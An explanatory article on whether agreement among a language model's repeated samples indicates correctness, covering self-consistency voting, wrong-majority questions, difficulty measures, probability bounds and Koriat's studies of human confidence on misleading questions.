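# Sample Agreement and Accuracy on Hard Problems

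## Vote share, accuracy and ways to measure difficulty

A large language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, usually picking each token by a random draw weighted by probability, so it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers therefore ask a question many times and count how often each answer appears. They tend to trust the most common answer if, say, 18 of 20 answers agree, but not if the answers scatter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists other uses of this count, such as deciding when to hand a question to a more expensive model and when to decline to answer.

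All of these uses assume that an answer is more likely to be correct when more samples agree on it. Hard questions can weaken that link in two distinct ways, because the model gets fewer answers right and because its wrong answers may agree with one another as strongly as right answers would. Majority voting can still pick the correct answer when only a fifth of the samples are right, provided the wrong answers all differ. It fails when the model repeats one wrong answer more often than it gives the correct one.

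### One question, twenty samples

An invented question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is (33 − 6) + (20 − 6) = 41. Overlooking "but not by both" gives 47, and adding 33 and 20 gives 53. Suppose two models answer the question 20 times each.

| | Model A | Model B |
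|---|---|---|
| Samples answering 41 (correct) | 11 | 5 |
| Samples answering 47 | 5 | 11 |
| Samples answering 53 | 2 | 2 |
| Samples answering 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Samples answering 39 | 1 | 1 |
| Plurality answer | 41 | 47 |
| Vote share | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Single-sample accuracy | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Each answer is a sample, and the counts in a column form that model's answer distribution. The *plurality answer* is the most common answer, whether or not it makes up more than half of the samples (many papers say "majority" in both cases). The *vote share* is the fraction of samples that give the plurality answer. *Single-sample accuracy* is the probability that a random sample is correct, and 20 samples give only an estimate of it. Unlike the vote share, it can't be estimated without the answer key, so the two models look equally trustworthy to someone who doesn't have the key.

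Ding writes the vote share as C = n_maj/K, where K is the number of samples per question and n_maj is the number that give the plurality answer. Single-sample accuracy is A = n_correct/K, and M is 1 when the plurality answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. A equals C when the plurality answer is right. When it is wrong, A is at most 1 − C, because only the remaining samples can be correct. A vote share of 0.9 therefore means that either 90% of the samples are correct or at most 10% are.

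For Model B this is a *wrong-majority question*, provided that 47 is its most probable answer and not just the most common one in these 20 samples. In that case, drawing 2,000 samples would make the wrong result more certain, because the vote converges on the model's most probable answer. The answer 47 is a *systematic error* because it recurs from sample to sample, while 39 and 40 are *scattered errors*. The *collision rate* measures this difference as the probability that two wrong samples on the same question give the same wrong answer. Model A has 9 wrong samples, which form 36 pairs, and 11 of those pairs match, so its collision rate is 0.31. Model B has 15 wrong samples, which form 105 pairs, and 56 of those match, so its rate is 0.53.

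The *answer space*, the set of answers a question allows, limits how widely errors can scatter. With four options, the vote share cannot fall below one quarter, and blind guessing typically puts about seven of 20 samples on the leading letter. If any integer from 0 to 999 is allowed, 20 blind guesses would almost all differ. A vote share of 0.4 is therefore close to what guessing produces on a four-option test, but guessing would very rarely produce it on an integer-answer test. For this reason, Ding treats vote share as a score to be audited, not as a probability of being right.

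### Self-consistency

The practice goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Researchers had already found that models do better when they write out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. They usually generated a single chain, taking the most probable token at every step. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google instead sampled 40 chains at random, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

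Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain, adjusted for length, made almost no difference, and PaLM scored 74.1% with this method. The model gave nearly the same probability to all its chains, good and bad, so the count of answers provided information that the probability of any one chain did not. Voting also did not help when a model could not do the task at all. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, scored 0.0% at joining the last letters of four words, both with and without the vote.

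Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the gain arises because correct chains of reasoning, however different, end at the same answer, while faulty chains are less likely to agree with one another. In the terms above, they supposed that errors mostly scatter. They also reported that vote share was "highly correlated with accuracy" and suggested treating a low vote share as a warning that the model cannot reliably answer the question. That finding came from 2022 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that are easy compared with those discussed below. It is good evidence that vote share tracked accuracy there, but it has little bearing on whether errors still scatter on problems the model usually gets wrong.

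When no answer key exists, researchers sometimes train a model on its own plurality answers, which are then called *majority labels*. If the model makes a systematic error, this training rewards that error.

### The test sets

Most of the later experiments use a few public tests. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 of them. Two of those competitions are also used as separate tests: the AMC and the harder AIME, which students qualify for by doing well on the AMC. Researchers usually use one year's problems at a time, and *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) gives the sizes of two common selections, AMC23 and AIME24.

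GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and GPQA Diamond is its most carefully filtered subset. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a rebuilt version of MMLU with harder questions and more answer options per question.

| Test set | Questions | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | Free-form number or expression |
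| AMC23 | 40 | Multiple choice in the contest itself |
| AIME24 | 30 | Integer from 0 to 999 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four options |
| MMLU | About 14,000 | One of four options |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | One of up to ten options (83% have ten) |

The contest sets are so small that a single problem changes an AIME24 score by 3.3 percentage points. A result based on one year of the AIME therefore needs either a very large effect or a second source of evidence.

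Three statistics describe how well vote share tracks correctness across a set of questions. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the questions by vote share matches their order by correctness, on a scale from −1 to 1. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen question with a right plurality answer has a higher vote share than a randomly chosen question with a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Calibration error is the average gap between the vote share and the fraction of plurality answers that are right, taken over groups of questions with similar vote shares.

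Rank correlation and AUROC depend only on the order of the vote shares, while calibration error depends on their values, so a model can score well on the first two and poorly on the third. If a model's vote shares all lie between 0.8 and 1.0 and it answers half of the questions correctly, the shares might separate correct answers from incorrect ones quite well but would still be far too high as probabilities.

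### What makes a question hard

Testing whether agreement is a weaker sign of accuracy on hard questions requires sorting the questions into *difficulty groups*, sets of similar difficulty that are analyzed separately. The most obvious way to sort them, by the model's own accuracy, is also the most misleading. If questions count as hard because the model usually fails them, accuracy in the hard group will be low by construction, even on questions where the samples agree.

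Suppose a hard group contains every four-option question on which single-sample accuracy is below 25%. On each question, the three wrong options share more than 75% of the probability, so at least one of them has more than 25% and beats the correct answer. With enough samples to make the vote reliable, the plurality answer is wrong on every question in the group, so a researcher who reports that voting fails on hard questions is only restating the selection rule. The effect is slightly weaker with integer answers, because a correct answer with 10% of the samples can still win if no wrong integer reaches 10%. Even so, most questions in such a group will have a wrong plurality answer.

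The vote share is still worth measuring on a group chosen in this way, even though the vote's failure is not a finding. On a four-option question with single-sample accuracy of 10%, the vote is bound to fail because the leading wrong option holds at least 30% of the samples, but its share can be anything from 30% to 90%. A share near 30% is a fair sign that the answer may be wrong, while a share near 90% looks exactly like a confident correct answer.

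Chance also distorts the results if researchers use the same samples to choose the questions and to test the vote. A model with a true accuracy of 30% on a question will get four or fewer of 20 samples right about 24% of the time, making the question look harder than it is. Choosing the questions with one batch of samples and measuring agreement on a fresh batch removes this distortion, but not the circularity, which would remain even with infinitely many samples.

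Measuring difficulty by other models' accuracy can avoid this circularity. MMLU-Pro ran eight small models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on the original MMLU and discarded the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. The answers of a model outside the eight did not affect which questions were kept. But that model may have been trained on much the same text and share many of the eight models' mistakes, in which case some of the circularity remains. Questions with a wrong answer in the key also pass this filter easily, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong.

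On hard science questions, the evidence that reasoning length measures difficulty is poor. Length is an appealing measure because it needs neither an answer key nor a second model, and a model presumably writes more when a question is harder. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sorted the 198 GPQA Diamond questions into five equal groups by the average length of the responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Accuracy was 44%, 34%, 22%, 33% and 41%, from the group with the shortest responses to the group with the longest. If length measured difficulty, the last group should have had the lowest accuracy. The dip in the middle may be noise (the test for a curve gave p = 0.083, and Bahuguna does not treat the pattern as established). Results from one small model on 198 questions cannot rule length out as a measure, and other models may behave differently, but a study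 that uses length alone needs to show that accuracy falls as length grows.

Human judgement is another way to measure difficulty. MATH labels each problem from 1 to 5 by its difficulty for people, following the ratings of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for competition mathematics. The labels rank problems within a subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than one in precalculus. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave six university students 20 problems each, to solve in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, making arithmetic errors on the other two.

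AoPS has a finer scale from 1 to 10, which *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reproduces. It puts problems 4 to 6 of an AIME paper at level 3 and problems 13 to 15 at level 6, so treating "AIME" as one difficulty group mixes problems that people find quite different in difficulty. Human ratings may not match what is difficult for a model, since problems that are hard for students may be routine for a model, and vice versa. But people assign these ratings without looking at the model's answers, so a drop in the value of agreement from level 1 to level 5 would reflect the model's behavior rather than how the problems were selected.

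### Why hard questions matter most

Vote share is useful when answers are difficult or impossible for a person to check, and GPQA gives a measure of how soon that happens. David Rein and colleagues had experts write the questions, then had other experts in the same field and skilled people from different fields answer them. The non-experts could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a question. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a web page that tracks models' scores on the test, experts answered 65% correctly and non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

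An intelligent outsider with a search engine and half an hour is thus only slightly more likely to answer correctly than someone guessing at random. If 17 of a model's 20 answers agree, that outsider has almost no other evidence to judge them by. The experts' score rises from 65% to 74% if mistakes they later recognised are excluded, but one specialist still could not confirm another's answer on many questions.

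Both figures describe the whole collection of questions before filtering, but Artificial Analysis mistakenly attributes them to the 198 Diamond questions. Diamond keeps only questions that experts could answer and most non-experts missed, so non-experts must score worse on it than on the full collection, which is the same circularity problem with people in place of the model.

Which problems count as hard also changes as models improve. Artificial Analysis lists a score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". GPQA's questions are still hard for people and for the smaller or older models that many studies of agreement use. Problems that are hard for the strongest models of late 2026 often have no answer key.

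## What probability theory predicts as accuracy falls

For a fixed model, prompt and question, each sample is an independent draw from the same answer distribution. The draws are independent even when many of them contain the same mistake, because a systematic error is part of that distribution. These facts let us work out how the vote changes as accuracy falls, and when a large vote share is evidence that the answer is right.

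### Why the vote settles on the most probable answer

We can compare a question's most probable answer with any one competitor by scoring each sample +1 for the most probable answer, −1 for the competitor, and 0 for anything else. Over many samples, the average score approaches the difference between the two answers' probabilities. That difference is positive, so the most probable answer eventually appears more often than the competitor. Because there are finitely many competitors, it eventually appears more often than all of them. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) prove the result this way in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, and their proof does not depend on which answer is correct.

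*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how fast this happens. Suppose there are N possible answers and the most probable one leads the runner-up by a probability gap γ. A vote of K samples then returns the most probable answer with probability at least

1 − (N − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2).

Models A and B from the invented counting question both gave their leading answer in 55% of samples and their runner-up in 25%. If those fractions were the true probabilities, γ would be 0.30 for both models, and with five possible answers, a vote of 100 samples would return the leading answer at least 95% of the time. This guarantee is the same for both models, even though Model A's leading answer is correct and Model B's is wrong.

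*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of samples needed for a reliably correct vote grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Halving Δ means about four times as many samples are needed. On a question with two possible answers, a model with 60% accuracy needs about 65 samples for the vote to be right 95% of the time, while a model with 55% accuracy needs about 270. If Δ is negative, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. The same paper shows that best-of-n, which uses a separate scorer to pick one sample, needs only about 1/Δ samples, because a scorer that can recognise the correct answer needs it to appear only once, whereas a vote needs it to appear more often than any other answer.

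### Two possible answers

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the voting error into two parts for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the single-sample accuracy and m the number of samples, which is odd to prevent ties.

- B is 1 if the most probable answer is wrong (ρ below 1/2) and 0 if it is right.
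- V is the probability that the vote, by the luck of the draw, differs from the most probable answer.
- U is the probability that the vote is wrong.

Then

U = (1 − B)V + B(1 − V).

When the model leans the right way, B is 0 and the vote is wrong only if the draw is unlucky, so U = V. When it leans the wrong way, B is 1 and the vote is right only if the draw is lucky, so U = 1 − V. More samples reduce V, and they do so exponentially:

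V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

They have no effect on B. The following table gives exact probabilities for two accuracies that lie equally far from one half.

| Samples in the vote | Vote is right, accuracy 0.6 | Vote is right, accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

At an accuracy of 0.4, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote of 101 samples is right only about 2% of the time. (The exponential bound of 13% is valid but too loose to be a good estimate.) Reducing accuracy from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers a single sample's success rate by 20 percentage points and the vote's by 96. Voting therefore turns a gradual decline in accuracy into a steep drop around one half, where a question goes from almost always being answered correctly to almost always being answered incorrectly.

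With two possible answers, the winning answer's vote share has the same distribution at an accuracy of 0.4 as at 0.6, because the change only switches which answer is more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally detect a wrong but decisive majority without outside supervision. They set that problem aside and propose a training method that aims only to limit the harm from unlucky draws.

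The decomposition also applies to a group of questions. Let w be the share of wrong-majority questions in the group, and suppose accuracy on every question is at least γ away from one half. The average voting error then differs from w by at most exp(−2mγ²). As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy approaches 1 − w, whatever the average single-sample accuracy is. For example, if a model's accuracy on every question falls from 55% to 45%, the accuracy of a large enough vote falls from 100% to 0%.

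### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the samples, because it only has to beat the most popular wrong answer. Suppose single-sample accuracy is 0.3 and the other 0.7 is spread over ten wrong answers with probability 0.07 each. The correct answer leads each wrong answer by 0.23, and the bound above guarantees that a vote of 200 samples is right about 95% of the time. If accuracy stays at 0.3 but a single wrong answer has probability 0.45 and the remaining 0.25 is scattered over others, the vote converges on that wrong answer. The winning share then settles near 0.45, compared with 0.30 in the first case, so the samples agree more when the vote is wrong.

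Accuracy alone therefore determines the outcome only at the extremes. The correct answer must win if its probability is above one half. On a question with N possible answers, it must lose if its probability is below 1/N, by the same argument as for four options. Between those limits, the result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. This uncertain range runs from 25% to 50% on a four-option test and from 0.1% to 50% on an AIME problem.

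Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, measure how wide this uncertainty is. In their example, a pool of 20 stored samples contains eight correct ones, and nine samples drawn at random from the pool vote on the answer. If all 12 wrong samples give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time. The model's accuracy is 40% in both cases.

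These are the two extremes for that pool, because merging two groups of wrong answers into one never makes the correct answer more likely to win the vote. A single shared error is therefore the worst case. When the number of options limits how far the errors can scatter, the best case is the most even split. On a four-option question, the 12 wrong samples can at best split 4, 4 and 4 across the three wrong options, and the vote is then right about 70% of the time. Multiple-choice tests therefore remove much of the protection that scattered errors give on open-ended problems, even when the model is equally likely to choose each wrong option.

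Gui and colleagues examined stored answers from recent reasoning models on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with up to ten options. Even when they knew how many samples were right, how many were invalid and how many options each question had, the accuracy of a nine-sample vote remained uncertain by 8 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also compared plurality voting with a rule that requires the correct answer to get more than half of the votes. Across 104 combinations of model and test, plurality voting scored higher by a median of 5.8 points. The extra points come from questions where the correct answer won because the other votes were split among several wrong answers.

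### Mixtures of easy and hard questions

Average accuracy over a test set is a poor guide to how often the vote fails, because the vote depends on each question's own distribution. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, using 50-sample runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, released by Ding, in four configurations. They calculated how often the plurality answer would be wrong if every question had the average accuracy and errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The predicted share was at most 0.6% of runs in three configurations and 8.8% in the fourth, but the observed share was between 42% and 60%. An average accuracy of 45% can come from a mix of questions the model nearly always gets right and questions it nearly always gets wrong, and the vote fails on all of the second kind.

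Chen and colleagues had used the same kind of mixture in 2024 to explain why accuracy under voting can rise and then fall as the number of calls to the model grows. They call a query hard if a vote over infinitely many calls gives the wrong answer, and easy otherwise. With two possible answers, a query is hard when its single-sample accuracy is below one half. Hard queries are the same as wrong-majority questions, so "hard" in their sense describes one model's answer distribution and need not match what people find difficult.

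The simplest case has two possible answers and two kinds of query. A fraction α of the queries are easy, with accuracy p₁ above one half, and the rest are hard, with accuracy p₂ below one half. Suppose 60% are easy with p₁ = 0.85 and 40% are hard with p₂ = 0.4.

| Calls | Right on easy queries | Right on hard queries | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
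| 21 | nearly 100% | 17% | 67% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 61% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Each added pair of calls makes the majority vote more accurate on easy queries and less accurate on hard ones. Single-call accuracy here is 0.35 above one half on easy queries and only 0.10 below it on hard ones, so the vote's accuracy levels off after fewer calls on the easy queries. Most of the gains therefore come within the first few calls, while the losses keep accumulating, and by 21 calls voting is no more accurate overall than a single call.

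The general condition follows from the change in overall accuracy when two calls are added to a vote of K. With M = (K + 1)/2, the change is proportional to

α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]^M − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]^M.

The first term is the gain on easy queries and the second is the loss on hard ones. Accuracy rises and then falls if the gain is larger at the start (M = 1) but shrinks faster as M grows. The gain shrinks faster when p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, that is, when p₁ is further from one half than p₂. In the example, the two terms start at 0.054 and 0.019, and p₁ + p₂ is 1.25, so both conditions hold. (The paper's theorem reverses the inequality for α, but the difference formula in its proof and its simulations both give the condition stated here.) If p₁ + p₂ is below 1, the loss shrinks faster, and accuracy can fall before it rises.

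Setting the change to zero gives the number of calls at which accuracy peaks:

K* = 2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the example, K* is 5.2, so five calls are best. Chen and colleagues tested the formula on 15 simulated mixtures, estimating α, p₁ and p₂ from 100 queries for each. It gave the best number of calls for every mixture, and those numbers ranged from 1 to 30. But estimating α, p₁ and p₂ requires knowing which answers are correct, so the formula can set the number of calls for new questions that resemble a labelled set, but not for a question whose type is unknown.

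Their experiments with a real model used GPT-3.5 and are now mainly of historical interest. They collected 400 answers per question and simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from those answers. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check with four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the vote grew from 2 to 1,000 calls. The paper illustrates easy and difficult queries with two claims. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on the first 67% of the time. On the second, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time. A model can therefore be right in a third of its samples and still be wrong in every large vote. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, slides from a later conference talk by Chen, Davis and colleagues, classifies 53% of the physics questions they took from MMLU as easy for GPT-3.5 and 47% as difficult. The split would differ for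 newer models, and the vote size at which GPT-3.5's accuracy peaked doesn't predict where theirs would peak.

More recent measurements mostly show small gains at moderate numbers of votes. Going from 9 to 17 votes raised average accuracy on SuperGPQA by 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points for the four model configurations that Gui and colleagues tested. On other tests with older models, the change ranged from −0.22 to 3.33 points. A nearly flat average cannot show that voting is harmless on individual questions, because gains on some questions can roughly cancel losses on others.

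Bahuguna found that voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, compared with a single sample. But average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The averages can rise because the possible losses are smaller than the possible gains. A wrong-majority question has single-sample accuracy below 50%, so voting can lower its accuracy by at most 50 points. On a four-option question where the correct answer narrowly leads, accuracy can rise from just above 25% to 100%. The observed extremes fit these limits, with largest losses of 47 and 46 points and largest gains of 66 and 70. The share of harmed questions includes any loss, so a question that falls from 3% to 0% counts as much as one that falls by 40 points.

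### How likely a strongly agreed answer is to be right

A user who sees 18 of 20 samples agree wants to know how probable it is that the answer is correct. Bayes' rule gives this probability from three quantities. As before, w is the share of wrong-majority questions in a difficulty group. Choose a threshold for strong agreement, such as a vote share of at least 0.75. Let a be the fraction of right-majority questions that reach the threshold and b the fraction of wrong-majority questions that reach it. If there are enough samples for the plurality answer to be the most probable one, then the chance that a strongly agreed answer is right is

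(1 − w)a / ((1 − w)a + wb).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 easy questions are wrong-majority questions (w = 0.05), a is 0.8, and b is 0.3. Strong agreement then occurs on 760 of the 950 right-majority questions and 15 of the 50 wrong-majority ones, so 98% of the 775 strongly agreed answers are right. In a group of 1,000 hard questions with w = 0.6, only 400 have a right majority. If a falls to 0.3, 120 of those 400 reach strong agreement. The group also produces 60 strongly agreed wrong answers if b is 0.1, or 180 if b is 0.3.

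| Group | w | a | b | a/b | Right, all questions | Right, given strong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 95% | 98% |
| Hard, errors rarely agree | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 40% | 67% |
| Hard, errors agree as often | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 40% | 40% |

Two effects produce the lower figures in the last column. The first is a lower *base rate*, the share of all questions on which the vote is right. The second is a loss of *discrimination*, which is how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. Bayes' rule in odds form shows the two effects as separate factors. The odds that a strongly agreed answer is right equal (1 − w)/w, the base rate expressed as odds, multiplied by a/b, the discrimination.

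The drop from 98% to 67% in the table comes entirely from the base rate, since the ratio a/b is slightly higher in the hard group than in the easy one. Strong agreement raises the chance of a right answer by 27 points in the hard group and by 3 points in the easy group. Agreement is therefore more informative in the hard group, although it is a less sufficient reason to trust an answer. In the last row the ratio is 1, so strong agreement does not change the chance of a right answer. If b exceeded a, strong agreement would be a reason to doubt the answer.

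The two effects also differ in whether they can be corrected. Anyone who has some questions of the same difficulty with known answers can correct for a lower base rate, by estimating that strong agreement now means a 67% chance of being right. Lost discrimination can't be corrected this way, because when a equals b the best possible correction assigns every answer 40%, which is accurate on average but useless for choosing which answers to trust. AUROC helps to tell the two effects apart because it compares one right plurality answer with one wrong one, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each, whereas calibration error mixes the two effects. If a study reports only how often strongly agreed answers were right in an easy and a hard group, readers can't tell which effect it found.

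Bahuguna's GPQA Diamond results include an example of each. The comparison of his two small models below counts a vote share of at least 0.75 as strong agreement and uses the observed plurality answers in place of the true most probable ones.

| Model | Plurality answer right | Strong agreement when right (a) | Strong agreement when wrong (b) | Right, given strong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
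| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 42% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31% | 16% | 18% | 29% |

For Qwen, strong agreement is about twice as common when the answer is right. Only 53% of its strongly agreed answers are right, mostly because Qwen gets so few of these questions right. With the same a and b, the figure would be 97% in a group where 95% of the plurality answers were right. For Llama, strongly agreed answers are right about as often as the rest. Strong agreement is slightly less common on its right answers than on its wrong ones, but only 35 questions reached the threshold, so the difference is well within chance. Llama's single samples are right 27% of the time on a four-option test, barely above guessing, so it has little knowledge for agreement to reveal. Bahuguna proposes no mechanism for the failure of agreement and treats it as an open problem.

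Probability theory constrains a more tightly than b. On a right-majority question, the vote share settles at the single-sample accuracy, so if the model gets such questions right less often, fewer of them can reach a threshold of 0.75. On a wrong-majority question, the vote share can be anything up to one minus the accuracy, a limit that rises as accuracy falls. How b changes therefore depends on which mistakes the model makes, which accuracy alone does not determine. If the errors scatter over many answers, b falls along with a, and agreement can still distinguish right majorities from wrong ones on very hard problems. If the model tends to repeat one wrong answer, b can stay high or increase while a declines.

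## Human confidence on questions that most people get wrong

How often samples agree on a wrong answer depends on the mistakes a model makes, and psychologists have studied a close human counterpart. People are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, suspected that their confidence follows the answer most people would give, which is right on most questions. Researchers can distinguish this from confidence that follows correctness only on questions that most people get wrong.

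### Confidence follows the majority answer

To separate them, Koriat gave 41 psychology students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions, deliberately including many that mislead people (*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, 2008). The students stated the probability that each of their answers was right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. After a short break, they answered all the questions again. Koriat sorted the questions by the first round of answers. A question counted as mostly right if at least 28 students answered it correctly, mostly wrong if at least 28 answered it incorrectly, and split otherwise.

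| | Mostly right | Split | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 57 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Average confidence | 77.8% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Correlation of confidence with accuracy (gamma) | +0.47 | +0.04 | −0.24 |
| Answers repeated in the second round | 89.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% |

(The article's text swaps the accuracy and confidence figures for the mostly right questions, but its overall averages fit only the order shown here.)

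Gamma pairs each person's right answers with that person's wrong ones, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. It is the fraction of pairs in which the person was more confident in the right answer, minus the fraction in which they were more confident in the wrong one. A gamma of −0.24 means that people were more confident in the wrong answer in about 62% of pairs. Accuracy is low in the last column because the questions were sorted by accuracy, but the sorting did not use confidence, so it did not guarantee a negative correlation.

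Students were more confident in the majority answer even when it was wrong, but by a smaller margin than when it was right. Koriat matched the 13 questions that most students got wrong with 13 that most got right, choosing ones with about the same level of agreement. Confidence in the majority answer exceeded confidence in the minority answer by 15.8 points on the mostly right questions and by 4.8 points on the mostly wrong ones. Something besides an answer's popularity must therefore affect confidence, and it favors right answers.

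The students' consistency in repeating their answers followed the same pattern as their confidence. On questions that most students got wrong, they were more likely to repeat a wrong answer than a right one. They also repeated more of their answers on these questions than on the split questions, where they were right more than twice as often.

### The self-consistency model

Koriat, in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), proposed a mechanism for these results. The model predates the voting method of the same name by ten years, but it also involves a kind of vote:

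1. A question brings to mind considerations, such as facts, associations and images, from a pool that people with similar experience largely share. Each consideration favors one of the two answers.
2. A person draws a small random sample from this pool. Koriat assumes about seven considerations, because people who had to list their reasons gave 3.17 on average and many considerations are hard to put into words.
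3. The person chooses the answer that most of the sample favors.
4. The more the sampled considerations agree, the more confident the person is.

Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favor one answer. By the binomial distribution, 87% of samples of seven considerations contain at least four that favor that answer, so 87% of people choose it. Six or seven favor it in 33% of samples, while six or seven favor the other answer in only 0.4%. People who choose the less popular answer therefore nearly always do so by four considerations to three or by five to two. On average, 74% of a person's considerations support their choice if they choose the popular answer, and 61% if they choose the other one.

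These steps are the same whichever answer is correct, so if the pool favors the wrong answer, the same figures apply with the labels swapped.

| 70% of the pool favors | People who answer correctly | Average support for a right answer | Average support for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 87% | 74% | 61% |
| The wrong answer | 13% | 61% | 74% |

A person has to draw an unusual sample to get a misleading question right, and unusual samples tend to be almost evenly divided. People who answer correctly are therefore less confident than those who answer incorrectly.

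Koriat also tested the model on repeated answers from the same person, which are closer to repeated samples from a language model. In an unpublished 1981 experiment, three students matched 84 pairs of foreign words with their English meanings on 20 occasions. All three were 2 to 6 points more confident when they gave their own more frequent answer. In the perceptual experiments of Koriat (2011), people judged several times which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. On the items they usually got wrong, they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones.

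If the model is right, confidence estimates whether the same choice would come up again, but the evidence for this is mixed. On 36 of the general-knowledge questions, confidence was 12.4 points higher than accuracy but only 6.8 points higher than the share of other students who gave the same answer. It was 12.8 points lower than the rate at which students repeated their own answers, so it was no closer to that rate than to accuracy. Koriat suggests that students may have remembered their first answers, which would inflate the repetition rate.

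Combining people's answers should push the result further toward the popular answer, as voting does with samples. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat had 40 pairs of students judge line lengths separately and then agree on an answer. Discussion made them more accurate on items that most people got right and less accurate on items that most people got wrong, leaving overall accuracy at about 57%. When pairs agreed on a wrong answer to an item that most people got wrong, their confidence averaged 80%, compared with 72% when they had judged those items alone. A second experiment, in which 40 pairs judged statements about geography, had the same outcome.

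Neither student could prove the answer to the other in either task. In reasoning tasks, groups often adopt a correct solution when one member has it, even if that member is less confident than the others. A plurality vote over a model's samples lacks this safeguard because it discards the reasoning.

### Why confidence looks reliable on ordinary questions

In *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018), Koriat collected 16 experiments with two-option questions on subjects including general knowledge, perception, memory and other people's preferences. For the 11 from his own laboratory, he separated the questions most people got right from those most people got wrong. In the other five, researchers elsewhere had labelled the misleading questions in advance. In all 16, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, except on the mostly wrong or misleading questions, where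 they were more confident in their wrong answers. The experiments are not fully independent, since several used the same materials, and two had only four mostly wrong questions each. But the same reversal appeared with material from other laboratories, so it is unlikely that one set of trick questions produced it.

Koriat argues that the usual positive correlation between confidence and accuracy comes from the questions researchers use. Evolution and experience have made people right about most of what they encounter, so they mostly get an ordinary sample of questions right. In one experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, accuracy was 53% on questions picked informally and 72% on questions chosen to represent their subject. When the popular answer is usually right, confidence that depends only on an answer's popularity will seem to depend on whether it is true. It is also difficult to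 write many questions on which people do reliably worse than chance, so few studies include enough of them to reveal the problem.

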